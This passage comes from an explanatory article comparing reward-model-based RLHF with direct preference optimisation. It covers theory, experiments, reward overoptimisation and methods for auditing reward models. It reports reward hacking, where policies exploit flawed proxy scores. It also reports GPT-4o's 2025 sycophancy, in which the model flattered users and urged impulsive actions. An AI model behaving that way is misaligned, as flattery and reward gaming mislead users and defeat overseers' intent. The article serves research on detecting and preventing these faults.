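The estimator that reaches the better rate is also hard to compute, because it must find the best set of $k$ features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its proved rate is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.0026 in the example, which is worse than DPO's 0.0001. The lower bound for DPO applies only from roughly $d^2\log d$ labels, and with that many labels the practical estimator always has a weaker guarantee than DPO. It may perform better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not establish an advantage for it.

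The advantage is also much smaller for the policies themselves. If we again ignore constants, the shortfall in value is at most 0.083 for the staged pipeline with the best sparse estimator and at least 0.1 for DPO. Beyond about 14 million labels, the two bounds no longer show that the staged pipeline is better.

The task is artificial in other ways. Every response in the dataset repeats its first token, and both learners start with the correct weights for the second. Shi and colleagues note that their theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens. The lower bound also assumes that the value of the continuation is unknown, although a developer could calculate it from the features and the reference policy. A direct learner that subtracted this value could then search for the sparse remainder.

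An experiment with ordinary networks agrees with the theorem. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, using separate labels for which response was better and which was safer. As the number of labels fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the claim that explicit rewards need less data, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity was the reason.

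### Earlier bounds and richer labels

Nika and colleagues had already found that the pipelines need different amounts of data, but in their analysis the difference came from the number of parameters. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy's log probabilities depend on a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. Leaving aside the reward lost to the KL penalty, the staged pipeline's shortfall in reward shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO's like $d_P/(\beta n)$. DPO's shortfall falls faster as $n$ grows, but if $\beta$ is fixed, the loss from the penalty does not shrink. The staged pipeline can avoid that loss by setting $\beta$ to zero, but DPO cannot, and with its best choice of $\beta$ its rate becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

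With 100 reward parameters, 10,000 policy parameters and a million labels, the rate is 0.01 for the reward model and 0.1 for the policy. Shi and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because it shows a difference even when both models have the same number of parameters.

Nika and colleagues also find an advantage for DPO when the reward class does not contain the true reward. In that case, the staged pipeline's bound includes a constant that remains however many labels are collected. The corresponding term in DPO's bound is at most $\beta$ times the divergence between the best policy in its class and the optimal policy, so the term vanishes as $\beta$ falls if the divergence stays bounded. That is a strong assumption, and it fails in the example with equally good formal and casual answers. As $\beta$ falls, DPO's policy stays uniform while the optimal policy becomes more extreme.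 The divergence between them grows as fast as $\beta$ shrinks, so the term does not vanish, and DPO keeps losing about a third of the reward.

A developer who is short of data can also collect more informative labels. When one response almost always wins, the labels show little about how much better it is. A standard guarantee for DPO therefore requires a number of labels that grows with $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Raising $R$ from 1 to 3 multiplies that factor by about 3,000. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds to each pair a rating gap, which estimates how much better the winner is. One of the paper's methods combines the DPO loss with a penalty on the squared difference between the rating gap and the gap in implicit reward.

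Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential factor, provided the policy class contains the optimal policies. They say the factor affects every known method that learns only from rankings, so it alone is no reason to choose or avoid an explicit reward model. Ratings in preference datasets often come from a strong language model. A developer who uses them can skip training a reward model, but still depends on the source of the ratings.

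### How the choice of comparisons can mislead DPO

DPO left the policy unchanged in the earlier example, but it can also make a policy worse than it was before training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this can happen even with unlimited data that are perfectly consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

Each reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. The rewards that a policy class can express through its log ratios form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. DPO finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward, where distance is the error in predicted win rates, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the weights,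 provided the comparisons cover enough pairs. Otherwise, the closest point depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

Gopalan and colleagues use the same kind of policy, with a single parameter that shifts it toward formal or casual answers. Suppose the formal answer now has a reward of 1, the casual one 2 and the mixed one 0, so the policy should favor the casual answer. If annotators compare formal with mixed 50 times and each other pair only 5 times, DPO mainly fits the preference for formal over mixed. This policy can fit that preference only by shifting toward formal, which makes the casual answer less likely even though it has the highest reward.

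| Policy | Formal | Casual | Mixed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, uneven comparisons | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal comparisons | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Exact staged optimum | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The last row is the exact solution of the staged objective for the true reward and $\beta=1$, the value that reproduces DPO's results in the table. A staged pipeline that has learned the true reward cannot end up with a lower average reward than the reference policy, because it can always stay at the reference without penalty. This guarantee does not hold when the reward model is bad.

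### How AuxDPO works

AuxDPO is the repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response, so that the policy no longer has to explain every preference by itself. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the staged policy, to a first approximation. The condition is

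$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference policy. It means that adding $\delta$ to the reward would give the policy no reason to move in any direction available to it.

In the example, this condition requires the same offset for formal and casual answers. AuxDPO can then split the true rewards for the formal, casual and mixed answers as follows:

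$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The policy can represent the first part by favoring casual answers. The offsets account for the rest, which is that both good answers beat the mixed one by more than this preference can explain. Together, the policy and the offsets fit every win rate exactly, so the number of comparisons for each pair no longer matters.

However, the policy in this split leans only half as far as the exact staged optimum. Its average reward is 1.20 instead of 1.42, though its KL-penalised value is only slightly lower, at 1.12 against 1.15. The theory relies on an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in that case, with unlimited data, AuxDPO reaches the staged optimum up to a small error.

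Large models raise a further difficulty for AuxDPO. The practical method has one offset for each response in the dataset, and Gopalan and colleagues expect the model to have far more parameters than offsets. Then, in general, only offsets of zero can satisfy the condition exactly on the sampled responses, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Their version for large models replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and adds a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. For a model with 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

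### Whether the repair replaces a reward model

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model either on part of the benchmark used for testing or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. They measured how often the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved this accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

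They also tested the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy before preference training was 25.4%. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In further tests, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. This fits the theory, because such restricted policies are most likely to be unable to represent the true reward.

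These results make AuxDPO a promising alternative to DPO, but Gopalan and colleagues compared it only with other direct methods, not with a staged pipeline trained on the same preferences. The gains therefore do not show that AuxDPO removes the advantage of a separate reward model. They also do not show whether AuxDPO needs fewer labels than DPO, since its guarantee assumes unlimited data and its offsets add quantities to estimate.

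AuxDPO corrects DPO by adding offsets that estimate the part of the reward the policy cannot express. Together, the policy and the offsets can represent any reward function. This correction supports part of the case for estimating a reward, but it doesn't require a developer to run reinforcement learning. Because each offset belongs to one response in the training data, the offsets cannot score a new response or help train another policy.

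## How staged and direct training compare in experiments

Unlike the tests of AuxDPO, several studies have trained policies with both staged and direct methods. DPO outperformed PPO in 2023, but PPO did better in 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each comparison held fixed.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison starts the staged and direct policies from the same model, trains them on the same preference labels, and evaluates them with the same judge. That judge should not be the reward model used in training, because any of its errors that the staged policy had learned to exploit would raise that policy's score. Tuning effort also affects the result, since PPO has many more settings than DPO and a badly tuned PPO run can leave a model worse than it was before training.

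Compute is harder to equalise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four models for PPO and two for DPO. PPO also has to generate responses during training, which is slow, so running both methods for the same number of training steps does not equalise compute.

Fresh samples, the responses a policy generates while it learns, are the hardest factor to match. PPO requires them but ordinary DPO never uses them, so a plain comparison of the two changes both the reward model and the source of the responses. Two hybrid methods help separate these changes. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the result before the next round. In distilled DPO, a developer trains an explicit preference model and then fits the policy's implicit reward to that model's outputs, without fresh samples.

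*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes both hybrids in a matched design. The policies and the preference model are all Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO runs for three rounds with a third of the prompts in each, so it uses no more prompts than the other methods. However, it generates eight responses to each prompt, so the methods are not matched on compute.

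### The DPO paper's results

In the first experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly.

We can learn little about reward models from that last result, because PPO with the true reward has no reward-model error. An exact optimiser with the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO on the objective they share, so the shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning.

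The researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled posts, so a shortage of prompts does not explain its lower scores.

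The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained base model. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute, and DPO did about as well or better.

### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested how much PPO's results depend on its settings. They trained a code model with 34 billion parameters on programming problems and gave it five attempts at each introductory test problem. The model solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning and 18.0% after a basic PPO run. Rescaling PPO's estimate of how much better or worse than expected a response did raised this to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

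The same changes mattered much less in dialogue, where they raised PPO's average score on a separate reward model from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611. When GPT-4 compared the fully tuned PPO policy with DPO, it preferred PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, with GPT-4 preferring PPO in 36% of cases and iterative DPO in 28%.

Xu and colleagues also measured safety, using the SafeRLHF dataset and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored the responses with models that were not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with the dataset, so zero means equally helpful.

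| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

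A better starting model and cleaner pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points without any change to the algorithm. Someone who saw only the second row would greatly overestimate PPO's advantage in safety. But the safest DPO policies were much less helpful than PPO's, and labelling fresh responses with a reward model did not fix that.

### The same labels for both pipelines

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the labels more tightly by using each of five preference datasets twice, once for DPO and once to train a reward model for PPO. They also took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, which scored 56.8 on average and 91.8 on safety before preference training. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and the safety score, which measures both toxic output and unnecessary refusals.

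| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | DPO safety | PPO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO did better than direct training on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The models it trained were also much more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

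PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points over DPO comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Without it, PPO trails DPO by 0.2 points. Volunteers labeled Chatbot Arena and seem to prefer more toxic responses, and training on their labels made both policies less safe than the starting model. The average is therefore evidence that PPO lost less safety than DPO from training on these labels, but it doesn't show that PPO learns safety better when the labels are good.

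Data quality affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm did. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later compared five datasets using the same DPO settings. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks before this training and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset.

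Using a larger reward model, or one trained on a broader mix of data, made little difference to the PPO policy's average score. Replacing a reward model of 13 billion parameters with one of 70 billion raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 53% to 58%. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the broader mix raised its score on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

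### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, which favoured the staged pipeline, are still among the best-matched comparisons. The dialogue tests of doubly robust preference optimization suggest that direct training does better, because that method beat PPO, which is staged, but only tied with DPO, which is direct.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school maths. The model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% of the test problems after training with SGRPO, an online method that compares several newly generated answers to each problem. It solved 49.1% after training with DPO, an offline method. Li concludes that the choice between online and offline training changes accuracy by about nine points and the choice of loss function by about one. None of 19 alternatives to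 the DPO loss did significantly better.

The nine-point figure depends on the online method and the model size, however. Two other online methods did worse than DPO at the same size (39.6% and 5.2%), and at 0.5 billion parameters DPO was slightly ahead of SGRPO. Li did not run the online methods on the larger models. Rankings among the direct methods also changed with size, with SimPO going from the worst of the main ones at 1.5 billion parameters to the best at 7 billion. These changes are a reason for caution about all results from small models, including those of Swamy and colleagues. Because the task was maths with checkable answers, Li's results are also more relevant to fresh samples than to reward models learned from people's preferences.

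Recent evidence on safety is scarcer. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference training reduces racial bias in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured how likely it was to attribute personality traits to each writer. Two direct methods, DPO and ORPO, and a reinforcement learning method, RLOO, all left this covert bias largely unchanged. The model's associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

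RLOO used a ready-made reward model, while the direct methods learned from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pipeline. It shows, however, that an explicit reward model does not by itself correct a bias that the preference data may barely address.

### Published training recipes

Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference data, according to Djuhera and colleagues, so outsiders can't reconstruct their full recipes. Open developers commonly fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then apply DPO to a public mixture of preference pairs, such as TuluDPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which advises practitioners rather than documenting what laboratories do, suggests GRPO, a relative of PPO, for later training on maths and code, with rewards from checkable answers. It suggests DPO for style and safety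 when compute is limited, and PPO when quality matters most.

Even recipes built on DPO can include a reward model, as NVIDIA's did for Nemotron 3. Djuhera and colleagues scored five public datasets with a reward model and found that in four of them its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. They combined these scores with ratings of prompt quality to select pairs for a new mixture, which was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key benchmarks. For many developers, then, the practical choice is whether to use the reward model to filter data or to score responses during training.

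### Overoptimisation against an explicit reward model

A reward model is a proxy for what people want. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy score while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the large model, then optimised against those proxies. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

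Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.4$. The true reward then peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20, and by 148 the whole gain has disappeared. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09 and moves out to a KL divergence of 106.

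Larger reward models and more labels improved the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not change the true reward at any given divergence, so its effect was no different from stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

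### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in direct training. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss). They used GPT-4 to judge the results.

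As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. Under weak KL constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. The decline remained after correcting for length, so the policies were not just learning to write longer summaries.

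The formula Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. But a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the match does not show that the two pipelines fail for the same reason.

The likely cause in direct training is that the labels leave most responses unconstrained. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. Both sequences became less likely, and much of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the data. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to the responses it sampled.

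Removing the reward model therefore removes only one route to the harm that people associate with reward hacking. The policy no longer searches for responses that a separate model overrates, but it can still move towards bad responses that no annotator has seen. Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO could reach by exploiting a fitted reward model minimises the DPO loss. The proof assumes that both pipelines can represent the same rewards, and it doesn't show how often DPO training reaches such a policy.

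These curves cannot show which pipeline degrades more. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar gain, so two methods with equal divergence may not have optimised equally. A better test would use the same loss for both pipelines.

### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with the IPO loss. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four datasets in place of people. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from those labels. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels, then used it to label fresh responses throughout training.

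Both policies overoptimised, but on all four datasets the online policy reached higher peak performance and generally did better at equal KL divergence. The researchers tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so tuning does not explain the difference.

They then saved all the responses and labels from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online result. The new policy trained on the same responses and preference-model labels as the online one, so these can't explain the gap between the two on the first three datasets. But it didn't get the responses in their original order, in which each one came from the current policy. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples need only be roughly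 current.

This fits Swamy and colleagues' argument, since the shuffled data held the same information about preferences but the training could not use it as effectively.

Results on code also show that PPO can outperform DPO without a learned reward model. Xu and colleagues used test cases to supply the rewards for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO. Before either kind of training, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. PPO raised this to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. Iterative DPO learned from answers sampled from the base model, while PPO sampled new answers from the policy as it changed. The two methods also used different losses, so fresh samples may not explain the whole gap.

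Training can get some of the benefit of fresh samples without a scorer. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, a hybrid method that adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. The penalty limits drift on responses the labels do not cover. But the policy can learn what people prefer from fresh responses only if someone or something judges them, and a reward model can do this far faster than people can.

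The reward model's own contribution is the quality of those judgments. Ivison and colleagues measured it separately by having different reward models choose the best of the same 16 responses to each prompt, so any difference in the results came entirely from the reward model. Choosing with the 13-billion-parameter model raised the average score by 5.8 points, and choosing with the 70-billion-parameter model raised it by 10.3.

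A reward model also lets a developer train on prompts that have no labelled responses. Training with PPO and a 70-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from a maths benchmark's training set raised accuracy on the benchmark's test from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from outside that dataset than with prompts from it. Fresh samples help little when the scorer cannot rate them accurately, as in Swamy and colleagues' test with hidden reference summaries.

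## What an audit of an explicit reward model can show

A policy trained on bad judgments will turn out badly, so a developer with a reward model may want to check its scores before training the policy. The direct pipeline has no separate scorer to check, which people who favour explicit reward models often cite as a drawback. An audit's value depends on what it can find and on whether the trained policy then behaves as the audit suggested.

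### Three meanings of "inspectable"

People who call a reward model inspectable may mean only that they can query it. Anyone who has the model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no policy would generate. They may also mean that someone can state its criteria in words, for example that it gives higher scores to confident answers and lower scores to refusals. The strongest meaning is that researchers can read its internal computation and trace a score to the parts of the network that produced it.

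A reward model can be inspectable in one of these ways but not the others. A developer can query it a million times and still have no short description of what it rewards. A description that predicts the scores well may not match how the model computes them, just as two critics can recommend the same films for different reasons.

### The argument for auditing rewards

Lambert made an early case for auditing reward models in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an Interconnects essay from early 2024. A reward model needs no special prompting and returns a single number, so an auditor can write two responses that differ only in viewpoint and see which scores higher. The same test on a language model involves choosing a prompt, sampling answers and interpreting them. Lambert also argues that intermediate products of training are good for accountability, and complains that developers treat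 the reward model as a by-product.

As an argument for keeping a reward model on safety grounds, this needs several steps:

1. Training makes the policy write more of what the reward model scores highly, so errors in the scores become faults in the policy.
2. An auditor can examine the scores more easily than the behaviour of a policy.
3. The examination finds the errors that matter.
4. The developer can correct those errors before training.
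5. An audit of the preference data or of the finished policy would have missed them, or found them too late.
6. Therefore a developer who keeps an explicit reward model ends up with a safer policy.

The overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues support the link between reward errors and policy faults, at least under heavy optimisation. The rest is less certain. Anyone can get scores from an off-the-shelf reward model, but they can be hard to interpret, as Lambert's own example shows. One such model gave "I love to walk" a score of −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" a score of 2.31. Adding ", what do you" raised the score slightly to 2.38, and finishing the question lowered it to 1.30.

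### Querying the model

An auditor can score every possible response when responses are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.

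Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". The Gemma model gave similarly low scores to "blacks". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups appear mostly in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so the reward model learns to give the terms themselves low scores.

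They also compared the scores with votes from a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Voters ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked the term about 6,600th on average. The voters are not a representative sample, and the prompt for this comparison asked for the greatest "single thing, person, or concept", which encouraged short answers without the context that normally determines whether a term is appropriate. Even so, a gap this large is the kind of error an audit should find, and the models' good results on RewardBench had not revealed it. The rankings also varied a lot between models, with one putting "Sports bra" first, so we can learn little about one reward model by auditing another.

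More realistic tests use whole answers to questions with known solutions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. An older model also favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, overcorrected and marked long answers down enough to rank some short wrong ones above them.

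The sycophancy test used only the questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, with a user's suggestion added to the prompt. A perfect reward model would favor the correct answer whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
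| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

These results support the claim that auditing scores is easy. The test needs no sampling from a policy, and the auditor can change one thing at a time. However, someone has to suspect sycophancy before testing for it.

### Putting the criteria into words

A method from OpenAI tries to describe a reward model without a list of suspected faults. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call it ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It searches for a written rubric that leads a language-model judge to the same preferences as the reward model. Each round of the search has four steps:

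1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with a set of criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. A second model, which stays fixed, uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. A rubric scores well if the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that score well.
4. The writer's next prompt includes feedback on which attempts worked and which did not.

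The measure of agreement is the KL divergence between the reward model's probability that the first response is better and the judge's, averaged over the pairs. If the reward model gives 90%, the divergence is 0.12 when the judge gives 70% and 0.37 when the judge gives 50%. A rubric therefore has to reproduce the strength of the reward model's preference as well as its direction.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In a top-scoring rubric for population A, relevance and concrete output came first, and concrete output was "highly valued" even with minor inaccuracies. The rubric also included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's view in a confident tone, and a possible penalty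 for caution. The rubric for population B favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes alone do not explain the contrast. Still, the first rubric would give a developer good reason to worry about flattery and confident errors.

The researchers also tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages look. The rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken. This is unsurprising given its training, but it would matter to anyone using the model as a general measure of web-page quality.

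### How far to trust a rubric

For population A, rubrics that ARGO fitted to the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which leaves a clearer pattern for a rubric to capture. If so, the reward model is useful for studying the preference data, even to a developer who never trains a policy against it.

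However, this comparison doesn't show that rubrics trained on the reward model's labels describe people better than rubrics trained on users' labels. Elsewhere in the article, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means that here too, the test favored the rubrics that were trained on the reward model's labels. If each kind of rubric was instead tested against its own kind of label, noise in the users' labels would lower the accuracy of the rubrics trained on them, however good those rubrics were.

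At 76% accuracy, the judge and the reward model also still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with half if the judge were guessing. A bias that affects only a few kinds of prompt could easily fall within that quarter. Sodhi and colleagues also acknowledge that ARGO's single rubric for a whole domain may be too coarse for material as different as sales reports and legal documents.

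Different rubrics can also describe the same scores. For population B, early rubrics used elaborate rules that capped the total score, later ones used percentage weights, and the final ones dropped most of both, while the reward model stayed the same. Agreement improved, so the later rubrics are better summaries, but the method does not guarantee that the reward model uses the criteria they list. Some of the agreement may also come from the judge's own scoring tendencies rather than the text of the rubric.

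It is even less clear what a developer should do with a worrying rubric. Sodhi and colleagues say they do not know how reliably deleting an unwanted criterion would improve the policy, and they propose training policies against edited rubrics to find out. *RewardExplainer* (2026) extracted six suspect patterns from 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model. The patterns included padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data aimed at such patterns improved three reward models' results on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general ability to judge. A verbal audit can therefore lead to a repair of the reward model, but this result does not show that the repaired model would produce a better policy.

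### Whether an audit would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy

The best-known case of a reward going wrong in a deployed assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

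According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

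Before release, OpenAI tested only the finished policy. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model because users had responded well.

A reward audit could plausibly have helped. The thumbs-up signal came from ordinary users, and the ARGO study's rubric for ordinary users described a preference for agreement and affirmation. Sodhi and colleagues themselves connect this finding to GPT-4o. Before training, a test like the one by Fein and colleagues could also have measured how much the new signal favoured agreement with mistaken users.

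But the fault was in how the rewards were combined. Suppose the primary reward puts a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the feedback reward puts it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it ends up 0.2 points ahead. Auditing each reward separately would give the same results in both cases, including the reassuring result that the primary reward scores flattery lower. The auditor would have to test the weighted total, and repeat the test whenever the weights changed.

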